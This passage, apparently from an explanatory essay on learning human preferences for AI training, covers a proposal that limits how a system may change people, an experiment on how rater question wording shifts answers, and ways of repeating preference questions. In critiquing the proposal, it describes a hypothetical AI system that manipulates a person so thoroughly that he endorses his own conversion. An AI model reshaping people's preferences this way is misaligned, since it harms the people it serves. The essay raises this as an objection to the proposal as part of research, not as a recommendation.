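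In the proposal, a system estimates how well a person's life will go along different paths and chooses among them, subject to limits on how it may change the person. One limit is that it should avoid worsening conflicts between the person's immediate wants, practical goals, identity and values. For example, someone who works longer hours to support their family may end up neglecting them. Another is that the person must endorse the whole path, judged by the preferences they have at the end.

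One objection to that second limit is that it permits manipulation. The converted Bob endorses his conversion, as he did under the final-reward objective. A thorough conversion would also leave little conflict among his wants and values, so a system could satisfy both limits by changing him more completely.

Kanwal and Tran anticipate the danger and also call for limits on manipulation and for beliefs that remain well grounded. These requirements could rule out Bob's conversion, since conspiracy theories are often false. But most of the protection would then come from these requirements, which depend on someone deciding how much change is too much and which kinds count as manipulation. Carroll and colleagues say designers cannot avoid these contestable judgements. The proposal would also give a system more reason to model how to change people, which is risky if the limits are badly set. It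 is a theoretical sketch, and nobody has tested it on people.

### Changing the questions

Researchers can also keep the model unchanged and change how they collect the answers. Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues (2026) did this in *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF*. Participants watched pairs of short routes taken by a delivery vehicle in a simple computer game and chose between them. The vehicle lost a point for each move, gained one for each coin and earned 50 for reaching its destination.

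People can judge such routes in at least two ways. They can add up the points earned along the route shown, as most algorithms assume, or they can measure how far the driver's decisions fell short of the best possible ones, which is called regret. A route that collects a coin while heading away from the destination may be preferred under the first standard but not the second. An algorithm that assumes one standard when people use the other will infer the wrong preferences from consistent answers.

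The researchers tried to bring people's answers into line with a chosen standard by showing them each route's points or regret, training them to calculate one of these, or rewording the question. Showing the figures worked for both standards, with about 40 people in each group, but developers could not do this in practice because they do not know the true rewards. Training also worked for both, with ten people in each group.

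Rewording the question had smaller effects, in groups of nine people each. Asking "Which path has better immediate outcomes?" instead of "Which path do you prefer?" moved answers significantly towards adding up points. Asking which path showed better decision-making moved them only slightly towards regret. In a version of the game with an element of chance, a question meant to encourage a third standard significantly moved answers towards regret instead.

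These results show that the wording of a question can change what the answers measure even when people have the same information about the rewards. The estimates are less certain than the significance tests suggest, because the tests compared hundreds of answers from only nine or ten people per group, and answers from one person tend to be alike. Answers that conformed to the assumed standard did not always help the algorithm. A model trained on answers from people who had learned to add up points recovered the true rewards less well than one trained on answers from untrained people.

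Training may also tire people. When participants learned to calculate regret in one game and then judged routes in another, their answers moved no closer to the regret standard. They reported more trouble concentrating than those who had learned the simpler standard. The researchers suspect fatigue, which would make raters' answers noisier. The experiment also gave everyone the same known rewards. With real preferences, nobody could check whether training had helped people express what they wanted or had taught them to leave something out.

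Repeating questions is a simpler change, and *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) recommends calibration tasks and periodic audits for raters whose labels drift. Developers can also use repeats to estimate the flip rate used to correct for slips, because how often two answers given close together disagree depends on how often people slip. They could estimate separate rates for easy and difficult pairs instead of assuming a single rate. If answers given weeks apart disagreed more often than answers given close together, that would be a reason to discount the older ones, although it would not show whether people had thought the change through.

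Researchers need to ask people why they chose as they did. Keswani and colleagues suggest that people who keep weighing many features and contradicting themselves may not have settled preferences yet, in which case developers should keep asking until they do. Alternatively, such people may prefer to judge each case afresh, so a system could follow their current answers while pointing out the contradictions. *Stayin' Aligned Over Time* (2026) proposes asking people to reflect after they have used an AI system's answers, because a single immediate judgement can miss how their evaluation develops.

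The reasons people give for their answers are imperfect evidence, since people may invent them afterwards, and the most consistent participants in the kidney study described their own priorities least accurately. But when someone has answered A seven times and B three times, a developer does not have to rely on explanations alone. After the person has rested, the developer can show them an early answer and a late one, ask which they stand by and why, and then repeat the original question a few days later.
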